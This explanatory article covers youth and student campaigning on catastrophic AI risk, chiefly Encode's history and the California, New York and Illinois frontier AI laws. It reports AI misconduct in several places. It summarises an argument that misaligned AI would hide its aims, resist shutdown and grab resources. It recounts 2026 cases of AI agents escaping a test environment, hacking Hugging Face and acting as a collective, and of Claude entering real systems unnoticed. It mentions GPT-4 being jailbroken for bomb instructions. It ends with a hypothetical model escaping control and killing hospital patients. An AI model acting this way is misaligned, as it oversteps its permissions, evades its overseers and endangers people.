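# Youth and student advocacy on catastrophic AI risk

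## Who campaigns on AI risk as students or young people, and what do they mean by catastrophe?

Youth and student advocacy on catastrophic AI risk is campaigning, mostly in the United States and Britain, by or among young people who fear that artificial intelligence could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Its best-known organisation, Encode, began in California in July 2020 out of concern about biased algorithms in the courts and took up catastrophic risk later. By the autumn of 2026 the field included lobbyists in Washington, university clubs, marches past AI companies' offices and a national class walkout. Many of the students who turn out care more about surveillance, jobs or data centres than about extinction, but they often march with people whose main concern is extinction.

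### Catastrophe, extinction and harm already under way

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or very large-scale damage, through misuse or loss of control. For example, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, describe the short-term fear as a malicious amateur using an AI model to make a virus that spreads widely. Laws set their own thresholds. The threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

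Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. An engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive it. Some campaigners use "catastrophe" to mean AI killing everyone. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the worry is "literally everyone on the planet dying".

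Near-term harms come from AI systems already in use. They include biased decisions, surveillance, job loss, damage to children and the burden of data centres. Encode's first campaign concerned biased decisions. According to The Hindu, California's Proposition 25 would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that assess the risk of releasing a defendant, and the group's founder objected that such algorithms were biased.

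The best-known public statement of the worry that AI could cause human extinction is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Critics focused on the company names. The progressive news site Common Dreams suggested that insiders with billions at stake were advertising their concern to persuade officials that they could regulate themselves. The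 statement specifies no mechanism, probability or policy, which helps to explain how so many people who disagree about all three could sign it.

Most signatories think catastrophe would come from humans losing control of AI. International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, summarizes the argument. Human ability is not the upper limit, so companies that keep improving AI will eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Once AI systems do AI research, each generation can help build the next, and years of progress may fit into weeks. Developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot reliably check which aims the training has produced. A system whose aims differed from its owners' would have reason to hide the difference, resist being switched off and acquire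 money and computing power, since those help with almost any aim. It could harm people without hating them, which The American Conservative, in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, illustrates with the common comparison to builders who do not stop work for an ant hill on their site. Companies continue despite the risk because a rival might build superintelligence first.

Critics dispute different steps in this argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that these are not. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, distinguished designing a lethal virus from making one, which fails if a single step is out of order. The probability estimates are also uncertain. Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but has also said that anyone who offers such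 a figure is guessing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that today's deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, and the most alarmed researchers accept this. Their claim is about the next systems, so evidence about current ones does little to settle the dispute.

### How extinction reached the general news

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 spread the argument about AI risk well beyond AI researchers. In July OpenAI said that a swarm of its experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction or knowledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Days later Anthropic revealed that its model, Claude, had entered the real systems of three organisations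 during internal tests, and that nobody had noticed for months. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) reported that later investigations found the OpenAI agents had worked together as a "collective".

That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development down.

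The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, and that their makers may not see it happen. It is much weaker evidence for runaway self-improvement, and almost no evidence either way about whether an AI system could kill people on a large scale.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but called the risk from present models low. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI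 could kill us all'*. Coxon had left before any company shares vested, which weakened the old charge that such warnings are marketing. Coxon feared what the pressure to race would do later, but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, a remark that was less widely repeated.

*Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report by Brittany Shammas (2026), describes a mother reading these warnings on the walk home from her children's school. A Bulgarian version of the report, Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, includes a poll in which 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend, but they suggest that the worry existed before the summer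 of 2026 and then became a topic of daily conversation.

### Four kinds of group

Encode, which usually works on legislation, is the main example of a policy organisation founded by young people. Sneha Revanur launched it at 15 to fight Proposition 25, and Encode now lists surveillance, disinformation, democratic erosion and potential catastrophic risk among its concerns.

Campus AI safety groups, such as the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard, teach students about risks from advanced AI and help them move into related work. This fits the field's long-standing approach of seeking change through jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game".

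The pause movements, by contrast, hold street protests. PauseAI, which is active in more than 14 countries, and Stop the AI Race admit people of all ages, so neither is a youth organisation, though both have student members. PauseAI's early protests were small. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* reproduces a Wired account of a London protest in May 2024 at which about 20 people, "mostly young men", tried out their chants.

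The general youth organisations worked on other issues before they took up AI. The Sunrise Movement describes itself in *100,000+ Students to Walk Out Alongside Workers in Largest One-Day Strike* (2026) as a movement to stop climate change and create millions of good jobs. When it joined a sit-in at OpenAI's Washington lobbying office in August 2026, student organiser Raya Gupta spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies. Gen-Z for Change, a progressive group that grew out of a network of TikTok creators, is another of these general organisations.

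Irreplaceable, the organisation behind the October 2026 walkout, fits more than one of these categories. It recruits people through concerns about electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety, and also wants to prevent AI systems that pose existential risks. Its slogan is "a say, a stake, a slowdown". It mobilised large numbers of students, but on its website it speaks for "everyday Americans" and does not mention a generation.

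A group may count as a youth group because young people founded it, lead it by making its decisions, staff it while others decide, or are the audience older people aim it at. A teenager founded Encode, and activists aged 22 and under wrote its agenda for AI policy up to 2030. In 2026 Revanur, now a final-year student at Stanford, is still its president, alongside a co-executive director in Washington. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Revanur that year, described Encode as having changed from a grassroots youth organisation to the head of a coalition of conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode is therefore youth-founded and still partly youth-led, but it no longer relies on young people alone.

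Youth events on AI can look similar from outside whether adult institutions or students organise them. *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards* (UN News, 2026) reports that the United Nations hosted more than 600 young people in New York on 12 August 2026 and that delegates presented a "Youth-led" declaration there. On the same day, the youth forum of the EY Foundation, a British charity, issued a manifesto, *Don't Build AI Without Us* (2026), which Social Tech Trust published. Young people may well have written every word of both documents, but an adult institution brought them together in each case, whereas students who set up their own organisation can decide its direction themselves.

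### Five demands that sound alike

Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to publicly commit to stop developing frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, if every other major lab credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined its San Francisco march because companies could conceivably meet this demand, which is rare for a protest movement. The condition also addresses companies' reluctance to act alone. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios found industry leaders converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. However, a chief executive could make the commitment and change nothing until every rival stopped, and someone would still have to verify that they had.

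PauseAI's British branch calls for a global pause on frontier AI research until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

In October 2026, students demanded a freeze on new AI development that would end only when political conditions were met. According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, they wanted companies to develop no new AI until ordinary people have a bigger part in decisions about its use, a share of the wealth it produces and better safeguards against its dangers. It would be hard to agree on when those conditions had been met.

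A ban on superintelligence is narrower, since it leaves today's models alone. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. De Boer reported in *AI Godfathers Lead Global Revolt to Pause Superintelligence Before Humanity Loses Control* that more than 800 public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, have called for a prohibition until there is a consensus that it would be safe.

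A data centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building the facilities that run AI. A single governor can order one. In July 2026 New York's Kathy Hochul stopped new construction above 50 megawatts for a year, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Such an order spares local people the noise, water use and electricity demand of a new site, but it doesn't restrict what companies train in their existing data centres.

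People often confuse these demands. FOX 5 DC reported, in *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, that the October protesters wanted to freeze data centres, then gave the organisers' actual demand, a freeze on AI development, one sentence later. An organiser in Denver also mixed the demands together, telling Denver7 within two sentences, in *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, that the crowd wanted a freeze on AI, a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres.

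### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- **July 2020:** Sneha Revanur launches Encode, then called Encode Justice. California's voters reject Proposition 25 in November.
- **23 May 2023:** PauseAI calls a protest at Microsoft's Brussels office to demand a summit on pausing AI.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **September 2025:** Activists go on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michael Trazzi fasts for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office.
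- **October 2025:** Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other public figures call for a ban on superintelligence.
- **28 February 2026:** PauseAI's British branch marches in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms from current AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, as PauseAI records.
- **11 July 2026:** Stop the AI Race marches through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's.
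- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **10 August 2026:** Police arrest 13 people at the sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office, by Sunrise's count in Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026).
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **20 October 2026:** Students walk out of class to demand a freeze on AI. The Italian broadcaster TGCOM24, in *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico*, counts protests in 31 states.

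## How did Encode come to campaign on catastrophic risk?

Encode took up catastrophic risk about three years after its founding, mainly because its founder, Sneha Revanur, changed her mind about how capable AI would become. She started the group, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020 to defeat a ballot measure on bail.

### Proposition 25 and the scoring of defendants

Revanur grew up in San Jose, the daughter of two software engineers, and used to think algorithms were neutral. She told Drollette in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2024) that an investigation of courtroom software changed her mind. The investigation, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, looked at COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending out of 10. COMPAS uses 137 questions, including one about whether a parent ever went to prison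 but none about race.

The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk rating, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had a lower-risk rating, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

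Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, rejected the analysis. A published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. The question is difficult partly because a score can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. Suppose that police rearrest 60% of the people a tool rates high risk and 20% of those it rates low risk, whatever their race. A rating then means the same thing for everyone. Suppose also that the tool rates 60 of every 100 people in one group high risk, but only 20 of every 100 in another. In the first group, 56 of every 100 people are not rearrested, and 24 of those 56 (43%) have a high-risk rating. In the second, 72 are not rearrested, and 8 of those 72 (11%) have a high-risk rating. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, only a perfect predictor could be fair in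 both senses.

The deeper objection is to the arrest data. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that a score built on the records of a racially biased justice system must reproduce that bias, with a "false veneer of scientific objectivity". On this view, equal accuracy for both groups does little to answer the objection, because the tool is accurately predicting whom the police will arrest.

In Proposition 25, Californians voted on whether to put into effect SB 10, a 2018 law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. The state's official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), explains that these tools assign points for traits that research links to reoffending or missing court, and that the total places the defendant at low, medium or high risk. One tool gives extra points to anyone under 22, and people who have repeatedly missed court dates also score more. The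 tool described in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) predicts missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests from nine factors, which all concern age, current charges or past record. It is much simpler than COMPAS, but the objection about biased records applies to both.

Under SB 10, jails would have released most people accused of misdemeanours within 12 hours, without a risk score. Court staff would have assessed most other people within 36 hours. They would generally have released those at low risk, held those at high risk until a first hearing, and followed local rules for those at medium risk.

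Opponents and officials disagreed about what this would do. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected fewer people in jail, because nobody would be held there for being unable to pay bail. Human Rights Watch, which also opposed cash bail, expected more people in jail, because judges could order people held without the option of bail and whoever controlled the tool could change its cut-offs. PPIC, a California policy institute, estimated that African Americans would be 12 percentage points more likely than others to be held for assessment, because everyone booked for a felony would have to be assessed.

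Revanur's group phoned voters, made explanatory material and worked with community organisations. Mrudula Rapaka, a Virginia high school student who saw Revanur's posts on Instagram, called Californians and asked them to vote no. In November, 56% of voters rejected the measure, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

The students had much stronger allies, so it is hard to credit them with the margin of about 13 points. LAist reported that the bail bond industry, whose livelihood SB 10 threatened, was on the same side as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California and the state's NAACP. Sam Lewis of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, which had wanted the law and hoped to amend it later, told Courthouse News that the industry had "strategically played us" by amplifying fears of the algorithm. The vote left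 cash bail in place and stopped the state from making risk tools compulsory, but it did not remove the tools already in use. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that courts in 49 of California's 58 counties were already using them.

### Facial recognition, policing and schools

After the vote, Revanur turned the campaign into a permanent organisation. She told Drollette that she chose the name Encode Justice to suggest building justice into technology from the start rather than shutting technology down.

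The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* described the group a little over a year after its founding. Members had lobbied in Washington for a national ban on facial recognition and worked on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State. They were planning school protests with the ACLU of Massachusetts to demand a state ban on facial recognition. Vidya Bharadwaj, the group's education director, emailed teachers offering to speak to their classes over Zoom. She told a computer science class in Mississippi about models that undervalue Black people's homes, and estimated that such talks had reached more than 3,000 students in four months. The group was also starting to look at software that monitors students during exams or tries to predict which of them will be violent.

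In 2022 Revanur advised the White House science office on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and her group lobbied senators when the project stalled. The office published the blueprint that year, but Revanur acknowledged that nobody can enforce it.

Local chapters did much of Encode's work. The North Carolina chapter's members were all high school and college students, most of them from the Research Triangle area. Its leader, Siri M., told EFF in June 2024 that the chapter had lobbied Cary's city council to adopt the ACLU's model bill on police surveillance, with support from the civil rights group Emancipate NC and others. It had also lobbied the state legislature on social media addiction and young people's data, written a policy memo for legislators and journalists, and gathered students' testimony about surveillance in schools. It hoped to campaign next on facial recognition and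 the surveillance of immigrant communities. Siri M. did not describe any law passed as a result of the chapter's work.

EFF's introduction to the interview lists the loss of human control over powerful systems among Encode Justice's concerns. By mid-2024 catastrophic risk had become part of the national organisation's message, but the North Carolina chapter's projects all concerned surveillance, privacy, social media or state technology policy.

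### How Revanur changed her mind

Revanur gave her fullest account of the change in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, recorded in May 2026. In 2020 she expected society to hand more and more authority to AI, and courts were her main example. She feared that the systems would not be good enough and people would trust them anyway because they were efficient. Friends who took advanced AI more seriously tried to change her mind, with little effect. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college. Using such models every day convinced her that she had been a "capabilities sceptic" and had been wrong. She now fears that society underestimates what AI will be able to do.

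Revanur was recalling this more than three years later, but her earlier interviews support the timing. She told Drollette that many new risks of catastrophic harm had become apparent over the previous year. For example, she said that people had "jailbroken" GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, getting round its safeguards to obtain instructions for making bombs, and that an AI system meant for drug discovery had designed tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. She also warned that people could lose meaningful control of AI. In February 2024 she told The Ink (2024), in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, that politicians should not wait for such a disaster before taking AI seriously.

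Both of her examples concern people misusing AI. Eric Xing's distinction between designing a virus and making one also applies to the chemical weapons, since making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. She offered no comparable example for loss of control. She said she was persuaded by the pace of progress and a new willingness to extrapolate from it. That is a reasonable way to form a view about future systems, but someone who expects progress to slow has little reason to agree with her.

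Revanur had always worried about people handing decisions to machines, so the change was smaller than it may look. She could worry about superintelligence without renouncing the campaign on bail, and for a while she promoted both concerns together.

### AI 2030

Encode Justice published *AI 2030*, its main attempt to combine them, in May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) contains 22 recommendations for governments and companies to carry out by 2030, grouped under five headings. Revanur was 19, and her four co-authors, Sunny Gandhi, Luke Drago, Adam Billen and Lysander Mawby, were all 22.

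The table sorts the recommendations by the harm each is mainly meant to prevent. A few could go in another category. Basic income, for example, is meant to address a level of job loss that has not happened yet.

| Heading | Near-term harms | Both | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build trust and human connection | Disclose AI in political advertising; limit deepfakes; protect free speech and anonymity; label AI output; tell users when they are dealing with a machine; let them opt out of embedded AI; give them control of their data; teach AI literacy; invest in ways to verify what is true | | |
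| Protect our fundamental rights and freedoms | Publish impact assessments; monitor tools in use and suspend harmful ones; guarantee redress; fund research on bias | | |
| Secure our economic future | Create a global retraining fund; consider basic income or cooperative ownership | Move research money towards AI that enhances people's abilities | |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons of destruction | | Ban offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control; invest in AI for peacekeeping | |
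| Cooperate for a safer today and tomorrow | Share AI's benefits and reduce environmental harm | Create a global institute for AI safety | Create a global authority over dangerous AI; pass national rules for the most advanced models |
| **Total** | **16** | **4** | **2** |

Most of the recommendations in *AI 2030* addressed near-term harms. The two aimed mainly at catastrophe were also the most ambitious. One was for a global authority that would set safety standards, "limit the proliferation of the most dangerous capabilities" and track large shipments of computing hardware around the world. The other was for national governments to monitor the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely, test the most advanced ones and hold negligent developers liable. Both also covered near-term harms, since the authority would protect privacy and the national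 rules would use existing laws against discrimination.

The authors argued that the agendas belonged together because AI's present harms and its future dangers both come from weak oversight. They wrote of a moral duty to "confront existing risks and future-proof for oncoming ones". The same measures can often serve both purposes. For example, a government that can make a company test a hiring tool for bias already has some of the powers and staff it would need to test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons. One of the economic recommendations also served both purposes by shifting research money away from maximising AI's capabilities, partly to protect jobs and partly because the authors saw "human disempowerment as a dangerous potential byproduct".

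The signatories came from both camps. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, were known for warning about advanced AI. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, and Maya Wiley, who leads a large coalition of civil rights groups, had worked on discrimination. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed. There were more than 300 signatories after about a day, according to a launch post also called *AI 2030*. In an essay for TIME that June, Revanur described AI as "otherwise rife with factionalism" and presented the list as an exception. The list was unusual, but the platform had 22 items, and people could easily have signed because they cared about five or six of them.

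The platform's wording made it even easier. The platform does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe", although Revanur was using such language in interviews at the time. It describes AI-assisted biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but hardly describes an AI system pursuing its own aims. Even its reference to "rogue systems" leaves open whether a person is behind them, because it says they "might be used" to attack networks.

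The authors did not define a foundation model or the most advanced systems precisely enough to show which companies the rules would cover. They wanted the global authority to have enforcement powers but did not explain what would happen if a major country refused to join. They did not rank the 22 items or ask for a pause, and they warned against heavy regulation of low-risk uses.

The South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* noted that one of the goals, a treaty on autonomous weapons, could follow an existing arms convention. Drago told the paper that reducing catastrophic risk was "probably primed for international cooperation", since Washington and Beijing were already discussing it. Revanur was more cautious about China because she thought its government might have different values and priorities.

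### From student network to professional staff

*AI 2030* came out when the student network was near its largest recorded size. Figures for its size differ partly because they are from different dates, and nearly all of them come from the group.

| Date | Size | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2020 | 10 friends and classmates, or "20 or 30 kids" | The Christian Science Monitor; Drollette |
| 2021, a little over a year after the founding | More than a dozen US chapters | The Christian Science Monitor |
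| January 2024 | 900 members in 30 countries | Drollette |
| May 2024 | 1,000 members, all under 25 | Revanur and colleagues |
| June 2024 | Over 1,000 students in more than 40 US states and 30 countries | EFF |
| 2026 | Ten staff; no membership figure | Encode |

In her essay for TIME, Revanur wrote that university clubs and youth groups representing more than 15,000 young people had joined the coalition behind *AI 2030*. That figure counts everyone in the organisations whose leaders signed up, so it doesn't show how many of them had read the platform.

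The group dropped "Justice" from its name in 2024. It was still Encode Justice in June, but it was "the youth tech advocacy group Encode" in press coverage it collected after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill it had co-sponsored. The student work continued for a time. A page that Encode still had online in April 2025 lists AI lessons for underserved young people in Chicago and testimony in favour of limits on facial recognition.

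By May 2026 Revanur was talking about the volunteer network in the past tense. She gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for abandoning it. The practical one was that a network of unpaid high school and college students was hard to keep up. The group could get students in a particular state to call their member of Congress, but she concluded that the political results did not justify the effort.

Her other reason was that people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed, so she could not honestly claim to speak for all of them. She preferred to bring together groups that already had settled views, such as parents whose children had died after using AI companions, and let them speak for themselves. Her point is fair and applies to any youth organisation, including Encode, which had claimed in *AI 2030* to represent "millions of young people across the globe".

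Qureshi, the interviewer, suggested that a grassroots group might be better placed than a professional one to make use of public anger about AI. In October of that year, Irreplaceable brought students out of class in dozens of states, which gave the suggestion some support, since large numbers of young people were evidently willing to act. The walkouts did not show whether those students could have helped negotiate the text of a bill, which had become Encode's speciality.

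Encode now describes itself as a "small advocacy team". Seven of its ten staff work in Washington, and they include two lawyers and three policy advisers. Its website lists no chapters and offers students no way to start one. It is unclear when each chapter closed, or whether some carried on under other names. Three of the five people who wrote *AI 2030* still run the organisation, Revanur as president and Gandhi and Billen as co-executive directors.

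Encode's official account of its founding has also changed. According to Revanur's biography on Encode's team page, she founded the group because she realised that advocacy would be crucial to "making AI go well", a common phrase among people who work on AI safety. The biography doesn't mention Proposition 25. The interview is the better guide because Revanur says plainly in it that criminal justice was her motivating example and that she had dismissed the larger risks.

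### Encode's position in 2026

Encode now treats catastrophic risk as a central concern, alongside existing harms. It describes itself as "pro-human pro-AI" and warns on its website that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty and "even entirely escape human control". Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode looks for political candidates who will act on catastrophic risk and also have ambitious plans on job loss and children's safety, a combination she had found rare. She named biological weapons as a threat politicians were neglecting because recent news had focused their attention on cyberattacks. She also worried that a future president might control superintelligence while Congress and the courts barely understood it.

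Encode's demands are more moderate than these fears might suggest. It wants a federal law stronger than the state laws it has helped to pass, including California's SB 53, and a well-funded federal body for testing AI. It is not campaigning for a pause, a freeze or a ban on superintelligence. Revanur explained that Encode often starts with something a few companies already do voluntarily, such as publishing a safety plan, and tries to make it compulsory for all of them. She thought that asking for too much too early could backfire, as SB 1047 might have to some extent.

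This approach depends on having time to build up from modest laws. Revanur acknowledged the problem, saying the risks might be high enough within a year or two to require "more aggressive things", and that Encode would be ready to support them. She also thought a disruptive cyberattack might create the political will. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

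## How have Encode's campaigns fared in legislatures and courts?

Encode helped pass laws on catastrophic AI risk in California and New York after California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, and it worked on a third law in Illinois. It also belongs to the alliance that has so far kept Congress from overriding such state laws. It has had less success in court. It filed a brief opposing OpenAI's change of corporate structure, but OpenAI still completed a restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode after it filed the brief.

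Encode co-sponsored two of Senator Scott Wiener's bills in California, where an outside organisation that wants a bill passed can sponsor it. Sponsors help with the text, collect supporters and answer objections. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that they can also be in the room when the details are decided, and she thought organisations rarely had so much access in other states.

### SB 1047 and the veto

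Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have regulated how companies build and release frontier models. According to the staff summary in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a safety protocol before it started training, a way to shut the model down and an assessment of its risks. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and it would have created a state board to oversee these requirements.

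According to a discussion on Lawfare, a developer would have had to test before release whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and then take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the bill as imposing strict liability, which would make developers liable for harm however careful they had been. That looks wrong, because a developer breaches a duty of reasonable care only by being careless.

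Encode's work on SB 1047 was mostly coalition-building. Revanur recalls recruiting labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating their letters of support while facing heavy industry lobbying and a "firestorm on Twitter". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Fisher Phillips attributes the veto to fears for California's competitiveness in AI. According to the legislative summary, Newsom agreed that the issue was urgent but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also uses size to determine which models it covers, so that objection can't have been decisive. It probably mattered more for a bill that could block a model's release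 than for one that mainly required disclosure.

### SB 53

Newsom set up a working group of experts in place of SB 1047, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The group's June 2025 report recommended more openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations, and Encode sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. It passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 45–7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

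The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Harm that meets the law's threshold counts as catastrophic only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count.

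A large developer must publish a safety plan that explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophic, what it does about that risk, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The plan must also cover risks from models used only inside the company. The developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases a model and send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own plan violates the law, so commitments that used to be voluntary are now enforceable, but the law does not set a safety standard that models must meet.

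The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees may report a substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. Other employees who discover such a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

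In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought it close to California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Legislators had dropped third-party audits before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

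New York went further than California in some ways. The final text of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must also file a statement naming their main owners before they develop or run a frontier model in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

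Illinois restored the audits and was the first state to require an independent one every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Under the Senate-passed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the review to take place on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

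In these audits, the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore follow it and pass.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York | SB 315, Illinois (Senate text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Developers covered** | Those training models with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California |
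| **Catastrophe** | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As California | As California |
| **Safety plan** | Adopted before training, with a means of shutdown | Published and followed | Published and followed | Published and followed, from 2028 |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
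| **Independent audit** | Yearly, from 2026 | None required | None required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | For serious violations, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### One incident under two laws

Suppose a large developer is running a new frontier model partly in New York. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, the developer discovers that the model has escaped its control, entered a hospital's network and disabled equipment, and that two patients have died.

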